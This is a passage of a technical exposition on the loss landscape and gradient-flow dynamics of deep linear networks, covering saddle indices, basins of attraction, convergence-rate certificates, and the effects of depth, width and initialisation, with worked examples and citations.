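Both right-hand sides are symmetric, so the left-hand sides are too, which means $\Sigma A^\top=A\Sigma$ and $A^\top\Sigma=\Sigma A$. Therefore $A\Sigma^2=\Sigma A^\top\Sigma=\Sigma^2A$. Since $A$ commutes with $\Sigma^2$, which is diagonal with distinct entries, $A$ is diagonal. The equation $\Sigma A=A^2$ then implies that each diagonal entry of $A$ is $0$ or $\sigma_i$.

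Each critical point is therefore labeled by its set $S$ of learned modes. Let $r \le k$ be the number of modes in $S$. For an unlearned mode $i$, the $i$th diagonal entry of the error $M$ is $\sigma_i$, so the two gradient equations force column $i$ of $W_1$ and row $i$ of $W_2$ to be zero. The remaining $2rk$ weights form two matrices whose product must equal the $r\times r$ diagonal matrix of learned strengths. This gives $r^2$ independent equations, so the critical points with label $S$ form a smooth family of dimension $2rk-r^2$.

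*The Landscape of Matrix Factorization Revisited* (Valavi, Liu and Ramadge, 2020) shows that inserting an invertible matrix between the layers turns any critical point into a standard one. For a square target of full rank, the standard point depends only on $S$, so this operation connects the whole family of critical points with the same $S$. The paper also shows that the operation preserves the numbers of positive, negative and zero Hessian eigenvalues. This is because it acts as an invertible linear change of coordinates on the weights, which can change the sizes of the eigenvalues but not how many have each sign. It is therefore enough to count the negative eigenvalues at one point of each family.

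### Counting the ways down

Consider the balanced point at which $r$ hidden units carry one learned mode each. The unit for mode $j$ has an incoming and an outgoing weight of $\sqrt{\sigma_j}$, and the other $k-r$ units are idle, with all weights zero. For an unlearned mode $i$ and a hidden unit, let $x$ be a small weight from input $i$ to the unit and $y$ a small weight from the unit to output $i$.

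If the unit is idle, $x$ and $y$ create a path of strength $xy$ for mode $i$ and have no other effect. The loss changes by $-\sigma_i xy$ to second order, which is the two-weight saddle again, with Hessian eigenvalues $\sigma_i$ and $-\sigma_i$. Each of the $(d-r)(k-r)$ pairs of an unlearned mode and an idle unit contributes one negative eigenvalue.

If the unit already carries mode $j$, the new weights also cause leaks. Input $i$ now reaches output $j$ with strength $x\sqrt{\sigma_j}$, and input $j$ reaches output $i$ with strength $y\sqrt{\sigma_j}$. The second-order change in the loss is

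$$\tfrac12\sigma_j(x^2+y^2)-\sigma_i xy,$$

with eigenvalues $\sigma_j+\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j-\sigma_i$. The second is negative exactly when the unlearned mode is stronger than the learned one, so that the unit would do better to switch.

All remaining weights connect hidden units to learned modes. They enter the quadratic part of the loss only through a sum of squares and add no negative eigenvalues. The index is therefore

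$$\text{index}(S)=(d-r)(k-r)+\#\{(i,j): i\notin S,\ j\in S,\ \sigma_i>\sigma_j\}.$$

This formula shows that every non-optimal critical point is a strict saddle. If $r<k$ and some mode is missing, the product $(d-r)(k-r)$ is positive. If $r=k<d$, the network has no idle units, and the index is zero only if $S$ contains the $k$ strongest modes, which give the best fit possible at this width.

For two modes of strength 3 and 1 and a width of at least 2, the families are as follows.

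| Learned modes | Loss | Index | Index at width 2 | Index at width 10 | Downward curvatures at a balanced point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | $2k$ | 4 | 20 | 3 and 1, $k$ times each |
| strength 1 only | 4.5 | $k$ | 2 | 10 | 3, $k-1$ times; 2, once |
| strength 3 only | 0.5 | $k-1$ | 1 | 9 | 1, $k-1$ times |
| both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

Baldi's remark that saddles with lower loss have fewer directions of escape is true of this table but not in general. With strengths 10, 2 and 1 and a width of 10, the saddle with only the strongest mode learned has loss 2.5 and index 18, while the saddle with only the two weaker modes learned has loss 50 and index 10. The high-loss saddle is still easier to leave, because its downward curvatures lie between 8 and 10, while those of the other saddle are 2 and 1.

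The literature contains the formula in pieces. Valavi and colleagues come closest. They list all the negative eigenvalues at balanced saddles, $-\sigma_i$ and $-(\sigma_i-\sigma_j)$, with the pairs that produce them, and counting these eigenvalues gives the formula. Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019), in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, state the count of pairs as a theorem for the case $r=k$. Shah (2026), in *Sharp Prediction Regret under Information Restriction*, determines all negative eigenvalues and their multiplicities for a related model, in which a factorised matrix of limited rank predicts a yes-or-no outcome. These also depend only on the spectrum of the target, the learned modes and the width.

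Trager and colleagues also explain why the index has two parts. They call a critical point pure if its product $W_2W_1$ is a critical point of the loss on the set of matrices the network can express, and spurious if it is critical only because of how the weights parametrise that set. A saddle with $r=k$ is pure. To leave it, the network must exchange a learned mode for a stronger one, and they give an explicit path that does this by rotating the weak mode's directions into the strong one's. The loss falls all along this path, for example from 4.5 to 0.5 with mode strengths 3 and 1 and a single hidden unit. A saddle with an idle unit is spurious. Giving the idle unit a small incoming weight from an unlearned mode leaves the product unchanged, but the gradient for the matching outgoing weight becomes nonzero.

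### Steepness within a family

Consider the single hidden unit that has learned the mode of strength 1 and misses the mode of strength 3. Multiply its outgoing weight by $a$ and divide its incoming weight by $a$. The product does not change, so the new point is still a saddle of the same family. The Hessian block for the missing mode becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}a^2&-3\\-3&a^{-2}\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its determinant is $-8$ for every $a$, so there is always one negative eigenvalue. For $a=1$ that eigenvalue is $-2$, but for $a=10$ it is only $-0.08$, so escape takes 25 times as long.

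Idle units can cause a similar slowdown when there are more inputs than outputs. The surplus inputs have no effect on the targets, and at a saddle an idle unit may have arbitrary weights from them. If $\omega$ is the sum of the squares of these weights, and the network has learned nothing yet, the eigenvalues $\pm\sigma_i$ for that unit become

$$\frac{\omega}{2}\pm\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\Big(\frac{\omega}{2}\Big)^2}.$$

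For $\sigma_i=1$ the negative eigenvalue is $-0.62$ at $\omega=1$ and $-0.01$ at $\omega=100$. Valavi and colleagues conclude that the curvature along the steepest descent direction has no negative upper bound that holds at every strict saddle.

Gradient flow conserves $C_1=W_2^\top W_2-W_1W_1^\top$, so a trajectory can only converge to saddles with the same value of $C_1$ as its starting point. Each balanced saddle is as steep as its representative in the table. If a balanced saddle has an idle unit, its steepest downward curvature equals the strength of the strongest missing mode. If it has no idle units, the curvature depends on the difference between two strengths, so gradient flow in a narrow network can be slow to leave the saddle when two modes are almost equally strong.

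### How width shrinks the slow region

At the origin nothing has been learned and every unit is idle, so the index is $dk$, half the number of weights. Take a $2\times2$ target with both strengths equal to 1. (Equal strengths do no harm here, because there are no learned modes to compare with.) The network has $4k$ weights, and the Hessian at the origin has $2k$ eigenvalues of $-1$ and $2k$ of $+1$. For starts drawn uniformly from a small ball around the origin, the slow-share formula of the two-weight section simplifies to

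$$\frac{V_{2k}^2}{V_{4k}}\,e^{-2kT}=\binom{2k}{k}e^{-2kT}.$$

| Width $k$ | Weights | Index | Factor $\binom{2k}{k}$ | Share still in the ball at $T=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 | $4\times10^{-5}$ |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 252 | $2\times10^{-11}$ |
| 10 | 40 | 20 | 184,756 | $2\times10^{-21}$ |

The binomial factor grows roughly like $4^k$. Each additional hidden unit therefore multiplies the share by about $4e^{-2T}$, or one hundredth at $T=3$.

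Width makes unusually long stays rare, but it does not remove the plateau, which still lengthens when trajectories start closer to the origin.

For $k\ge d$, the saddles that miss only the weakest mode have the smallest index, so they are harder to leave than the origin. Each has $k-d+1$ independent descent directions, all with curvature $-\sigma_d$ at a balanced point. The set of all starting points that lead to a saddle has codimension $k-d+1$.

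### Why almost every start reaches a global minimum

Proving that last statement, or even the weaker one that the trapped starts have zero volume, requires handling whole families of saddles. Chitour and colleagues gave a proof for a single hidden layer in 2018. They assume that different sets $S$ give different values of the loss. Almost all data satisfy this, but strengths 5, 4 and 3 do not, because missing the first mode adds as much to the loss as missing the other two. Under this assumption, each family is a closed, smooth surface with its own loss value.

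The central step is to show that the Hessian has no zero eigenvalues except along the family, and the block computation shows this. The pairs that involve an unlearned mode have eigenvalues $\pm\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j\pm\sigma_i$, all nonzero. The weights attached to learned modes produce $r^2$ positive eigenvalues and $2rk-r^2$ zero ones, and the number of zero ones equals the dimension of the family. (The dimension formula given by Chitour and colleagues agrees with this only when the width equals the number of outputs.) The family's tangent space, the set of directions in which one can move without leaving the family, is therefore exactly the kernel of the Hessian.

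The flow is at rest along the family, and it contracts or expands exponentially in every direction across it. Mathematicians call this normal hyperbolicity. If any direction across the family had a zero eigenvalue, higher-order terms would determine the outcome, as in the example $x^2+y^3$.

If a learned mode and an unlearned mode have the same strength, the eigenvalue $\sigma_j-\sigma_i$ is zero. But the learned direction can then rotate freely between the two modes, so the family gains a dimension corresponding to the zero eigenvalue.

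For normally hyperbolic sets, a theorem of Hirsch, Pugh and Shub gives a stable manifold, a smooth surface made of the nearby points that the flow carries to the family. Its codimension equals the index, the number of expanding directions. The theorem requires a compact set and the families extend to infinity, so Chitour and colleagues apply it to a bounded piece of the family around each saddle. A trajectory that starts close enough to a saddle but off the stable manifold therefore moves away along the expanding directions, and its loss eventually falls below the saddle's.

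The rest of the proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a set $G_0$ of positive volume leads to saddles. Choose a point of $G_0$ such that every ball around it contains a part of $G_0$ with positive volume. Almost every point of $G_0$ qualifies. Its trajectory converges to some saddle.
2. Keep only the part of $G_0$ very close to this point and follow the flow until this part lies inside the neighbourhood of that saddle. Gradient flow is smooth and reversible, so the volume remains positive.
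3. Remove the points on the stable manifold, which has zero volume. All remaining trajectories drop below the loss of the saddle. After some further time, a part of positive volume has done so.
4. This part still consists of points that lead to saddles, now with a strictly lower loss. Repeat the argument with it.

The loss has at most $2^d$ critical values, so the repetition must stop. When it does, gradient descent converges to global minima from a set of positive volume, which contradicts the assumption that it converges to saddles from every point in that set. The union of the basins of all saddles therefore has zero volume.

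Bah, Rauhut and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Deep Linear Neural Networks*, reach the same conclusion with a different proof. They first show that gradient flow avoids strict saddles, extending a theorem about first-order methods, and then show that all saddles of a two-layer network are strict. This proof requires only one negative eigenvalue at each saddle, so the loss values need not be distinct.

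Bah and colleagues also drop the conditions that the outputs must not outnumber the inputs and that the hidden layer must be at least as wide as the output. Their result therefore covers autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their input through a narrow hidden layer, for which almost every starting point leads to the best fit that the width allows. Chitour and colleagues assume more about the data but describe the basins in more detail. Near each family, the basin is a single smooth sheet of known codimension, and every trajectory that starts near the sheet but not on it goes on to a lower loss.

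Neither proof extends directly to deeper networks, where some saddles are not strict and the conjecture of Chitour and colleagues is a harder problem.

### A certificate with a rate

Both theorems cover almost all starting points but do not show how long training takes from any of them. *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (Zhang and Peyré, 2026) gives a condition on the initial weights that guarantees convergence to a global minimum at or above a certain speed. The result holds for any smooth loss of the product $W_2W_1$ whose squared gradient norm is at least $2\kappa$ times the gap between the loss and its lowest value. The squared loss used here satisfies this with $\kappa=1$.

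Along gradient flow the squared loss falls at the rate

$$-\frac{d\mathcal L}{dt}=\|W_2^\top M\|_F^2+\|MW_1^\top\|_F^2 .$$

If every eigenvalue of $W_1^\top W_1$ is at least $a_+$ and every eigenvalue of $W_2W_2^\top$ is at least $a_-$, the right-hand side is at least $(a_++a_-)\|M\|_F^2=2(a_++a_-)\mathcal L$, and the loss decays exponentially. But these eigenvalues change during training and could shrink towards zero. Zhang and Peyré find lower bounds on them that stay constant.

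Stack $W_1^\top$ on top of $W_2$ to form a $2d\times k$ matrix $B$, and let $K=BB^\top$. Its diagonal blocks are $W_1^\top W_1$ and $W_2W_2^\top$. Let $J$ be the diagonal matrix with $d$ entries of $+1$ followed by $d$ entries of $-1$. Then define

$$a_+=\max\{a\ge0: K-aJ\succeq0\},\qquad a_-=\max\{a\ge0: K+aJ\succeq0\},$$

where $\succeq0$ means that a symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The support gap is $g=a_++a_-$. Gradient flow multiplies $B$ on the left by an invertible matrix $\Phi_t$ with $\Phi_tJ\Phi_t^\top=J$, so $K-aJ$ becomes $\Phi_t(K-aJ)\Phi_t^\top$ and keeps the signs of its eigenvalues. Consequently $a_+$ and $a_-$ are constant, and their values at the start bound the two diagonal blocks for all time. The result is

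$$\mathcal L(t)-\mathcal L_{\min}\le\big(\mathcal L(0)-\mathcal L_{\min}\big)\,e^{-2\kappa g t}.$$

The more familiar matrix $C_1$ gives the same gap, because the nonzero eigenvalues of $JK$ are those of $B^\top JB=W_1W_1^\top-W_2^\top W_2=-C_1$. This matrix has at most $d$ positive and at most $d$ negative eigenvalues. If it has $d$ positive eigenvalues, $a_+$ is the smallest of them, and otherwise $a_+$ is zero. The same holds for $a_-$ and the negative eigenvalues. The gap is positive when the matrix has $d$ positive or $d$ negative eigenvalues.

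In the two-weight network the gap is $|w_1^2-w_2^2|$, and the bound reduces to the decay rate $e^{-2|q|t}$ that Wendin and Altafini derived. Chitour and colleagues had already proved exponential convergence to a global minimum under half of the condition in their 2018 paper. They assumed that $C_1$ has as many positive eigenvalues as there are outputs, which amounts to $a_->0$.

How many starting points qualify depends on the width:

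- **$k\ge2d-1$.** For almost every start, $C_1$ has at least $2d-1$ nonzero eigenvalues. Since neither sign can have more than $d$, one of them must have exactly $d$, and the gap is positive. At these widths the certificate gives another proof that almost every start succeeds, this time with a rate.
- **$d\le k<2d-1$.** A region of positive volume qualifies, and another does not. For $d=k=2$ the gap is positive when $C_1$ is positive or negative definite. If all weights are independent Gaussians with equal variance, this happens with probability $1-\pi/4$, about 21%.
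- **$k<d$.** The gap is always zero.

When the gap is zero, the certificate is inconclusive. The theorem of Chitour and colleagues implies that almost all of the uncertified 79% at $d=k=2$ still reach a global minimum.

### Random weights at finite width

The simplest case is $K=\nu I$, for which $a_+=a_-=\nu$ and the loss decays at least as fast as $e^{-4\kappa\nu t}$. Independent Gaussian weights with variance $\nu/k$ give $K=\nu I$ only on average, but Zhang and Peyré show that a similar rate holds for sampled weights. If the average of $K$ has rank $\rho$ and support gap $\bar g$, a width of order $(\rho+\log(2/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ ensures with probability at least $1-\delta$ that the support gap of the sampled $K$ is at least $(1-\varepsilon)\bar g$.

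For $K=\nu I$ the rank is $2d$, the number of inputs plus the number of outputs. An initialisation with zero outgoing weights and incoming weights of variance $2\nu/k$ needs less width, because the average of $K$ then has rank $d$ but the same gap of $2\nu$, and so the same rate. In general, setting one layer to zero in this way reduces the required width from the sum of the input and output dimensions to the smaller of the two.

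Gaussian weights in both layers do not always allow such small widths. With $D$ inputs, one output and at most $D/16$ hidden units, the gap is exactly zero with a probability that approaches one exponentially fast in $D$, although the average matrix has a gap of $2\nu$. Zhang and Peyré leave open whether these runs converge. For the squared loss, almost all of them do, by the theorem of Bah and colleagues.

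The initial loss can also be large. The random product $W_2W_1$ adds $\nu^2d^2/(2k)$ to the expected initial loss, so a width $k$ proportional to $d$ preserves the rate, but the initial loss grows with $d$.

### Starts with zero gap

Gradient descent gets stuck at some starting points with zero gap. Zhang and Peyré give an example with two inputs and two outputs, in which the target has strength 0 in mode 1 and strength 1 in mode 2. One hidden unit has a weight of 1 from input 1 and no outgoing weights. Another has a weight of 1 to output 1 and no incoming weights. The product of the weight matrices is zero, the loss is $\tfrac12$, and the gradient vanishes because no weight touches mode 2. The conserved matrix has eigenvalues $+1$ and $-1$, but a positive gap would require two eigenvalues of the same sign.

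This starting point is a strict saddle. Giving the first unit a small weight $x$ from input 2 and a small weight $y$ to output 2 changes the loss by $\tfrac12y^2-xy$ to second order, and the Hessian of this expression has an eigenvalue of $-0.62$. The second unit gives another direction with the same eigenvalue. The network therefore escapes the saddle after almost every perturbation, within a few units of time unless the perturbation is very small.

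For networks with one input, one output and any width $k$, Zhang and Peyré show that if the target $\beta$ is positive, the only starts that converge to the saddle are those with zero gap and a product that is negative or zero. These are the starts in which each hidden unit's outgoing weight is the negative of its incoming weight. They form a subspace of dimension $k$ in the space of $2k$ weights, and its codimension $k$ agrees with the index formula at the origin. For $k=1$ this is the line $w_1=-w_2$.

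A small positive gap indicates a delay, but the guaranteed rate can exaggerate it greatly. In another example Zhang and Peyré consider a $2\times2$ target with the single mode $e_1e_1^\top$ and a diagonal initial $K$, with entries $\delta$ for mode 1 and $2-\delta$ for mode 2 in both layers. The initial loss, the product and the total squared size of the weights are the same for every $\delta$, but the gap is $2\delta$. The learned strength $p$ of mode 1 obeys

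$$\frac{dp}{dt}=2\sqrt{p^2+\delta^2}\,(1-p),\qquad p(0)=0,$$

and reaches one half after roughly $\tfrac12\log(2/\delta)$. For $\delta=0.001$ that takes 3.8 units of time, by which point the loss has fallen to a quarter of its initial value. The bound $e^{-4\delta t}$ guarantees this only after about 347. The certificate uses the speed at the slowest moment for the whole run, whereas the mode's growth accelerates as soon as $p$ exceeds $\delta$.

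## Three or more weights in a row

Every saddle of a two-layer network is strict. One more layer ends this, even if each layer has only a single unit. Take a chain of $L\ge3$ weights with the loss

$$\mathcal L=\tfrac12\,(w_1w_2\cdots w_L-1)^2 ,$$

and write $p$ for the product of the weights and $e=1-p$ for the remaining error. Gradient flow moves each weight at the speed

$$\frac{dw_j}{dt}=e\prod_{i\ne j}w_i .$$

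Recall that the saddles are the points where at least two weights are zero. For $L=3$ they are the three coordinate axes.

At a saddle, the diagonal entries of the Hessian are zero. The entry for weights $i$ and $j$ is minus the product of the other $L-2$ weights, which is nonzero only if $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the only zero weights. Wendin and Altafini conclude that a saddle with exactly two zero weights is strict, with one negative eigenvalue, and that a saddle with three or more is non-strict because its Hessian is zero. At the point $(a,0,0)$ with $a>0$, the eigenvalues are $0$, $a$ and $-a$. Nearby, the loss is roughly $\tfrac12-a\,w_2w_3$, which has the same shape as the two-weight saddle with a target of strength $a$. The negative curvature weakens as $a$ shrinks and vanishes at the origin.

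### The exact basin

By the conservation law, the differences between the squared weights never change. The squared weights all rise or fall at the same rate,

$$\frac{d(w_j^2)}{dt}=2ep .$$

If a trajectory converges to a saddle, at least two weights tend to zero. Those weights must have started with the same magnitude, and no other weight can have started with a smaller one.

Suppose at least two weights tie for the smallest magnitude, and that this magnitude is not zero. These weights can only reach zero together, which would put the trajectory on a saddle, and gradient flow cannot reach a critical point in finite time. The product $p$ therefore keeps its sign. If $p$ is positive, the magnitudes grow or shrink as $p$ approaches 1. If $p$ is negative, $ep$ is negative and all magnitudes shrink. The trajectory must converge to a critical point, and since $p$ can't become positive, that point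 is a saddle.

A starting point leads to a saddle exactly when it is already a saddle, or when the product of its weights is negative and at least two of them share the smallest magnitude. If that smallest magnitude is $m$, each weight $w_k$ then ends at magnitude $\sqrt{w_k^2-m^2}$. For example, $(-0.5,\,0.5,\,1)$ converges to $(0,0,0.87)$.

If one weight is strictly smallest in magnitude and the product $p$ is negative, all magnitudes shrink until that weight reaches zero, while the others are still nonzero. Its speed at that moment is the product of the others, so it passes through zero and changes sign. This makes $p$ positive, and all magnitudes then grow until $p=1$. For example, the start $(-0.5,\,0.6,\,1)$ leads to the minimum $(0.87,\,0.93,\,1.23)$. If the second weight is 0.501 instead of 0.6, the trajectory still reaches a minimum but passes close to the saddle $(0,0,0.87)$. Each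 further tenfold reduction in the gap between the magnitudes of the first two weights adds about 2.7 units of time to convergence.

For $L=3$, the basin in the region where all three weights are negative consists of three flat sheets. On each sheet, two weights share the smallest magnitude. The sheets divide the region into three parts according to which weight will change sign, and they meet along the ray $w_1=w_2=w_3$, which leads to the origin. At any depth, requiring two weights to share the smallest magnitude imposes a single equation, so the basin of all saddles together has codimension one.

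Each further weight that shares the smallest magnitude adds one to the codimension. The starting points that converge to the origin form $2^{L-1}$ rays, with codimension $L-1$. The non-strict saddles therefore attract a smaller set than the strict ones, although their Hessian does not rule out any starting points. This explicit solution applies only to scalar weights without a weight penalty, which would break the conservation law. For matrix chains, Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg use a change of coordinates called a blow-up.

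The starting points that lead to the origin have zero volume, so a start drawn from a distribution with a density avoids them with probability 1, but a start drawn from another distribution may not. *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2018) gives the example of orthogonal initialisation, which sets every layer to a random orthogonal matrix. In a chain, this means each weight is $+1$ or $-1$. All the weights then have the same magnitude, so if the steps are small, every draw with a negative product, which is half of them, leads to the origin.

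### The delay at each depth

Most starts avoid the basin, but they can still take very long. If all weights equal $w$, they stay equal, and the flow reduces to $dw/dt=w^{L-1}(1-w^L)$. Until $w$ is close to 1 the last factor hardly matters. Integrating $dw/dt=w^{L-1}$ from $w_0$ up to 1 takes

$$T=\frac{w_0^{-(L-2)}-1}{L-2}\quad(L\ge3),\qquad T=\log\frac1{w_0}\quad(L=2).$$

| Depth $L$ | Time from $w_0=0.5$ | Time from $w_0=0.1$ | Time from $w_0=0.01$ |
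|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 99 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 333 | 333,000 |
| 10 | 32 | $1.25\times10^7$ | $1.25\times10^{15}$ |

When the omitted factor is included, the product takes 2.3, 9.1, 333 and $1.25\times10^7$ units of time to reach one half from $w_0=0.1$, so the approximation is good. At depth 10, gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 would need more than a billion steps. All of these starting points lie outside the saddle's basin and lead to a global minimum.

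Among small starts with the same root mean square, equal weights are close to the fastest. Let $u$ be the root mean square of the weights. Its square changes at the rate $2ep$, and $p$ is at most $u^L$ by the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. So $du/dt\le u^{L-1}$, with equality only while the weights are equal and the error is 1. Since $p$ cannot come near 1 until $u$ does, no start with a root mean square of 0.1 or less is appreciably faster than the table's middle column.

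The slow region around the origin is therefore a solid ball, rather than the thin strip around the basin that occurs with two weights. At depth 10, every start within distance 0.32 of the origin is delayed by at least about 12.5 million units of time. For any initial distribution with positive density at the origin, the probability of a delay longer than $T$ is at least proportional to $T^{-L/(L-2)}$. This bound is $T^{-3}$ for three weights and $T^{-1.25}$ for ten, whereas for two weights the probability falls like $e^{-T}$.

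### Random starts in long chains

Xavier initialisation, which is common in practice, draws the entries of each $d\times d$ matrix independently with mean zero and variance $1/d$, so that signals keep their average size from layer to layer. In a chain, $d=1$, so the variance is one. Shamir proved that the number of steps gradient descent takes from such starts grows exponentially with depth.

The loss in this result is $f(w_1\cdots w_L)$, where $f$ is strictly increasing above $-\tfrac12$ and takes appreciably lower values somewhere below that. The squared loss with target $-1$ is an example. This is equivalent to a target of $+1$, since flipping the sign of one weight and of the target leaves the rest of the run unchanged. The initial distribution must not concentrate near zero, and the average magnitude of a weight must be below one. Among distributions with mean zero and variance one,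 this average is about 0.8 for a Gaussian and equals one only for a random choice between $+1$ and $-1$.

Under these assumptions, the number of steps needed to come within a fixed distance of the lowest loss is at least $e^{c_1L}$, with probability at least $1-e^{-c_2L}$, for constants $c_1,c_2>0$. This holds even for step sizes that grow exponentially with depth. The proof has three steps:

1. The average magnitude of a product of $L-1$ independent weights is the average magnitude of one weight to the power $L-1$. It shrinks exponentially, so with overwhelming probability every entry of the gradient is exponentially small at the start.
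2. The gradient could in principle grow quickly nearby. But doubling a product requires changing its factors by a sizeable proportion, so the weights must move a distance that depends on the smallest of them. With high probability the smallest weight is not nearly as tiny as the gradient.
3. Steps of size about $e^{-2CL}$ then have to cover a distance of about $e^{-CL}$ for some constant $C$, which takes exponentially many of them. Throughout, the product stays near zero and the loss stays on its plateau.

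A product of many weights is typically close to zero, even when the initialization preserves the average size of a signal. For Gaussian weights of variance one, the mean square of the product is exactly one at any depth, but only because of rare large draws. The logarithm of a weight's magnitude averages $-0.635$, so a typical product of 10 weights has magnitude 0.002 and a typical product of 50 has magnitude $10^{-14}$.

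Shamir's other theorem covers weights near 1, the scalar version of starting each layer near the identity matrix. If the weights differ from 1 by at most an inverse power of $L$ and the target is $-1$, the number of steps is again exponential in $L$. The weights decrease together until each lies between 2/3 and 3/4. The product is then below $(3/4)^L$ and progress almost stops, but at least one weight still has to become negative to reach the target.

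The crossing time follows from the conservation law. Suppose there are seven weights and the target is $-1$. If the smallest weight is $x$ and each of the other six is $\sqrt{x^2+c}$, then $x$ moves at speed $(x^2+c)^3$ near zero, and the whole crossing takes about $1.18\,c^{-5/2}$ units of time. If the smallest weight starts at 0.95 and the others at 1, then $c\approx0.1$ and the crossing takes about 370 units. If the smallest starts at 0.995 instead, the crossing takes about 118,000 units.

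Shamir also proved a nearly matching upper bound for the squared loss with a negative target. If the magnitudes of the initial weights differ from one another by at least an inverse power of $L$, and their product starts above the target, then $e^{\tilde{O}(L)}$ steps suffice, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors of $L$. The condition on the magnitudes keeps the starting point away from the basin. Finite steps conserve the differences of squares only approximately, so the proof instead uses the fact that, while all weights are positive, the gap between the smallest weight and any other never shrinks, which means the smallest crosses zero alone.

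To see whether matrix networks behave similarly, Shamir trained chains of 2 to 8 matrices of size $25\times25$ towards the target $-I$. Each setting had 50 runs, which ended when the loss fell below 0.1 or after a billion steps. The number of steps appeared to grow exponentially with depth under Xavier initialisation. The same happened when the matrices started near the identity with small random perturbations of variance $1/(25L)^2$ per entry, but not with the larger variance $1/(25L)$. In additional experiments with other losses, Shamir found that exponential slowness was not particularly common.

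Shamir's explanation is that a scalar product has to pass through zero to change sign, whereas a matrix product can go around the zero matrix. The matrix product must still pass through a singular matrix here, because the $25 \times 25$ matrix $-I$ has determinant $-1$ and the initializations near the identity have positive determinants. But only one of the 25 singular values has to be zero there. The experiments stop at depth 8 and use a single target, so they show that training can be slow in matrix networks but do not establish a rate.

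### Wide layers

Width can remove the exponential delay. Du and Hu (2019), in *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent with Xavier initialisation reaches a global minimum quickly if every hidden layer has width of order

$$L\,r\,d_y\,\kappa^3,$$

ignoring logarithms and assuming that the best linear map is not too large. Here $r$ is the rank of the input data and $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of $X^\top X$. The loss then comes within $\epsilon$ of its minimum after about $\kappa\log(1/\epsilon)$ steps, which is also what ordinary linear regression needs. The depth does not appear in this number.

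The required width grows linearly with depth because each random layer slightly changes a vector's length, and these changes accumulate. A suitably scaled Gaussian layer of width $m$ changes the logarithm of the length by about $-1/(2m)$ on average, with variance $1/(2m)$. Over $L$ layers, the mean change is about $-L/(2m)$ and the variance is $L/(2m)$, so lengths are roughly preserved when $m$ is much larger than $L$. At depth 100 and width 1,000, a vector typically loses about 5% of its length, with a standard deviation of about 22%. At width one, the corresponding loss is the exponential collapse in Shamir's theorem.

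Du and Hu show that training does not undo this. The distance each layer moves during training has a bound independent of $m$, while the layer itself gets larger as $m$ increases. The singular values of all the partial products that enter the gradient therefore stay within constant factors of their initial values. This keeps the squared gradient at or above a fixed multiple of the excess loss, which is impossible close to a saddle. Achour and colleagues reinterpret the proof as showing that gradient descent on wide enough networks encounters no non-strict saddle.

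Du and Hu present their bound and Shamir's as joint evidence that deep networks need wide layers, but Shamir's theorem concerns width one, and Du and Hu leave open whether their own width requirement is tight. *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks* (Hu, Xiao and Pennington, 2020) shows that the necessary width does grow linearly with depth for Gaussian weights, while a width independent of depth is enough for orthogonal weights. The orthogonal result does not extend to width one, where orthogonal initialization fails half the time.

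### Balanced starts

Careful initialisation can also avoid the delay, without extra width. Arora, Golowich and colleagues (2018), in *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, assume that $XX^\top/m$ is the identity, where $m$ is now the number of training inputs, and that no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output. They place two conditions on the start. The layers must be approximately balanced, meaning that every $C_j$ is small. And the product $W$ must have a deficiency margin $c>0$ with respect to the target $\Phi$:

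$$\|W-\Phi\|_F\le\sigma_{\min}(\Phi)-c ,$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value. Any matrix that is as close to the target as $W$ then has all its singular values at or above $c$. Since the loss never rises, the product stays away from rank-deficient matrices throughout training.

In a chain with target 1, the margin means $c\le p\le2-c$, so it rules out the negative products that lead to saddles. If the weights are also exactly balanced, each has magnitude $p^{1/L}$, and the loss obeys

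$$-\frac{d\mathcal L}{dt}=2L\,p^{2-2/L}\,\mathcal L\ \ge\ 2L\,c^{2-2/L}\,\mathcal L .$$

The loss decays exponentially. Arora and colleagues extend this result to matrices, approximate balance and finite steps, provided the step size shrinks at least as fast as $1/L^3$ with depth $L$.

Neither balance nor a margin is enough on its own. If an even number of weights start equal and the target for their product is $-1$, gradient descent keeps them equal at any step size, so their product is an even power and never negative. Arora and colleagues prove a general version of this failure for balanced starts without a margin. They also show that without balance, no single step size works for all starts that have a margin.

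The margin is a strong requirement. With a single output, small Gaussian weights meet it with probability close to one half, since a short product vector must point into the same half of the space as the target. With many inputs and outputs, the probability is exponentially small, as Du and Hu point out.

For a single output, the other half of the starts generally succeeds too. *Global Convergence Analysis of Deep Linear Networks with A One-neuron Layer* (Chen, Lin and Zhang, 2022) covers gradient flow from every exactly balanced start in networks with at least one layer of width one, which includes the single-output case. With two or more inputs, the product vector can turn around the origin, and it reaches the target unless it starts in exactly the opposite direction. In the worst case it first shrinks, no faster than about $t^{-L/(L-2)}$, while turning toward the target only at a power-law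 rate. It converges exponentially once it has turned and started to grow. With a single input, the product is a number and cannot turn, so a balanced chain with a negative product converges to the origin at the same power-law rate as the shrinking vector.

Arora and colleagues tested balanced starts on a regression task with 128 features and one output. With independent Gaussian weights, a network of three layers and width 32 converged within a few hundred steps for a range of standard deviations. For eight layers the range was narrow, and outside it training was extremely slow or did not finish within a million steps. They then drew the product matrix at random and gave each layer the $L$-th roots of the product's singular values. With this balanced start, both networks converged quickly at almost every standard deviation they tried.

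The delay formula accounts for the difference. If $L$ equal weights have a product of 0.01, each is $0.01^{1/L}$, and the delay is 2.3 units of time at depth 2, 3.6 at depth 3, and 4.9 at depths 5 and 10.

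## Deep matrix networks: which saddles the Hessian identifies

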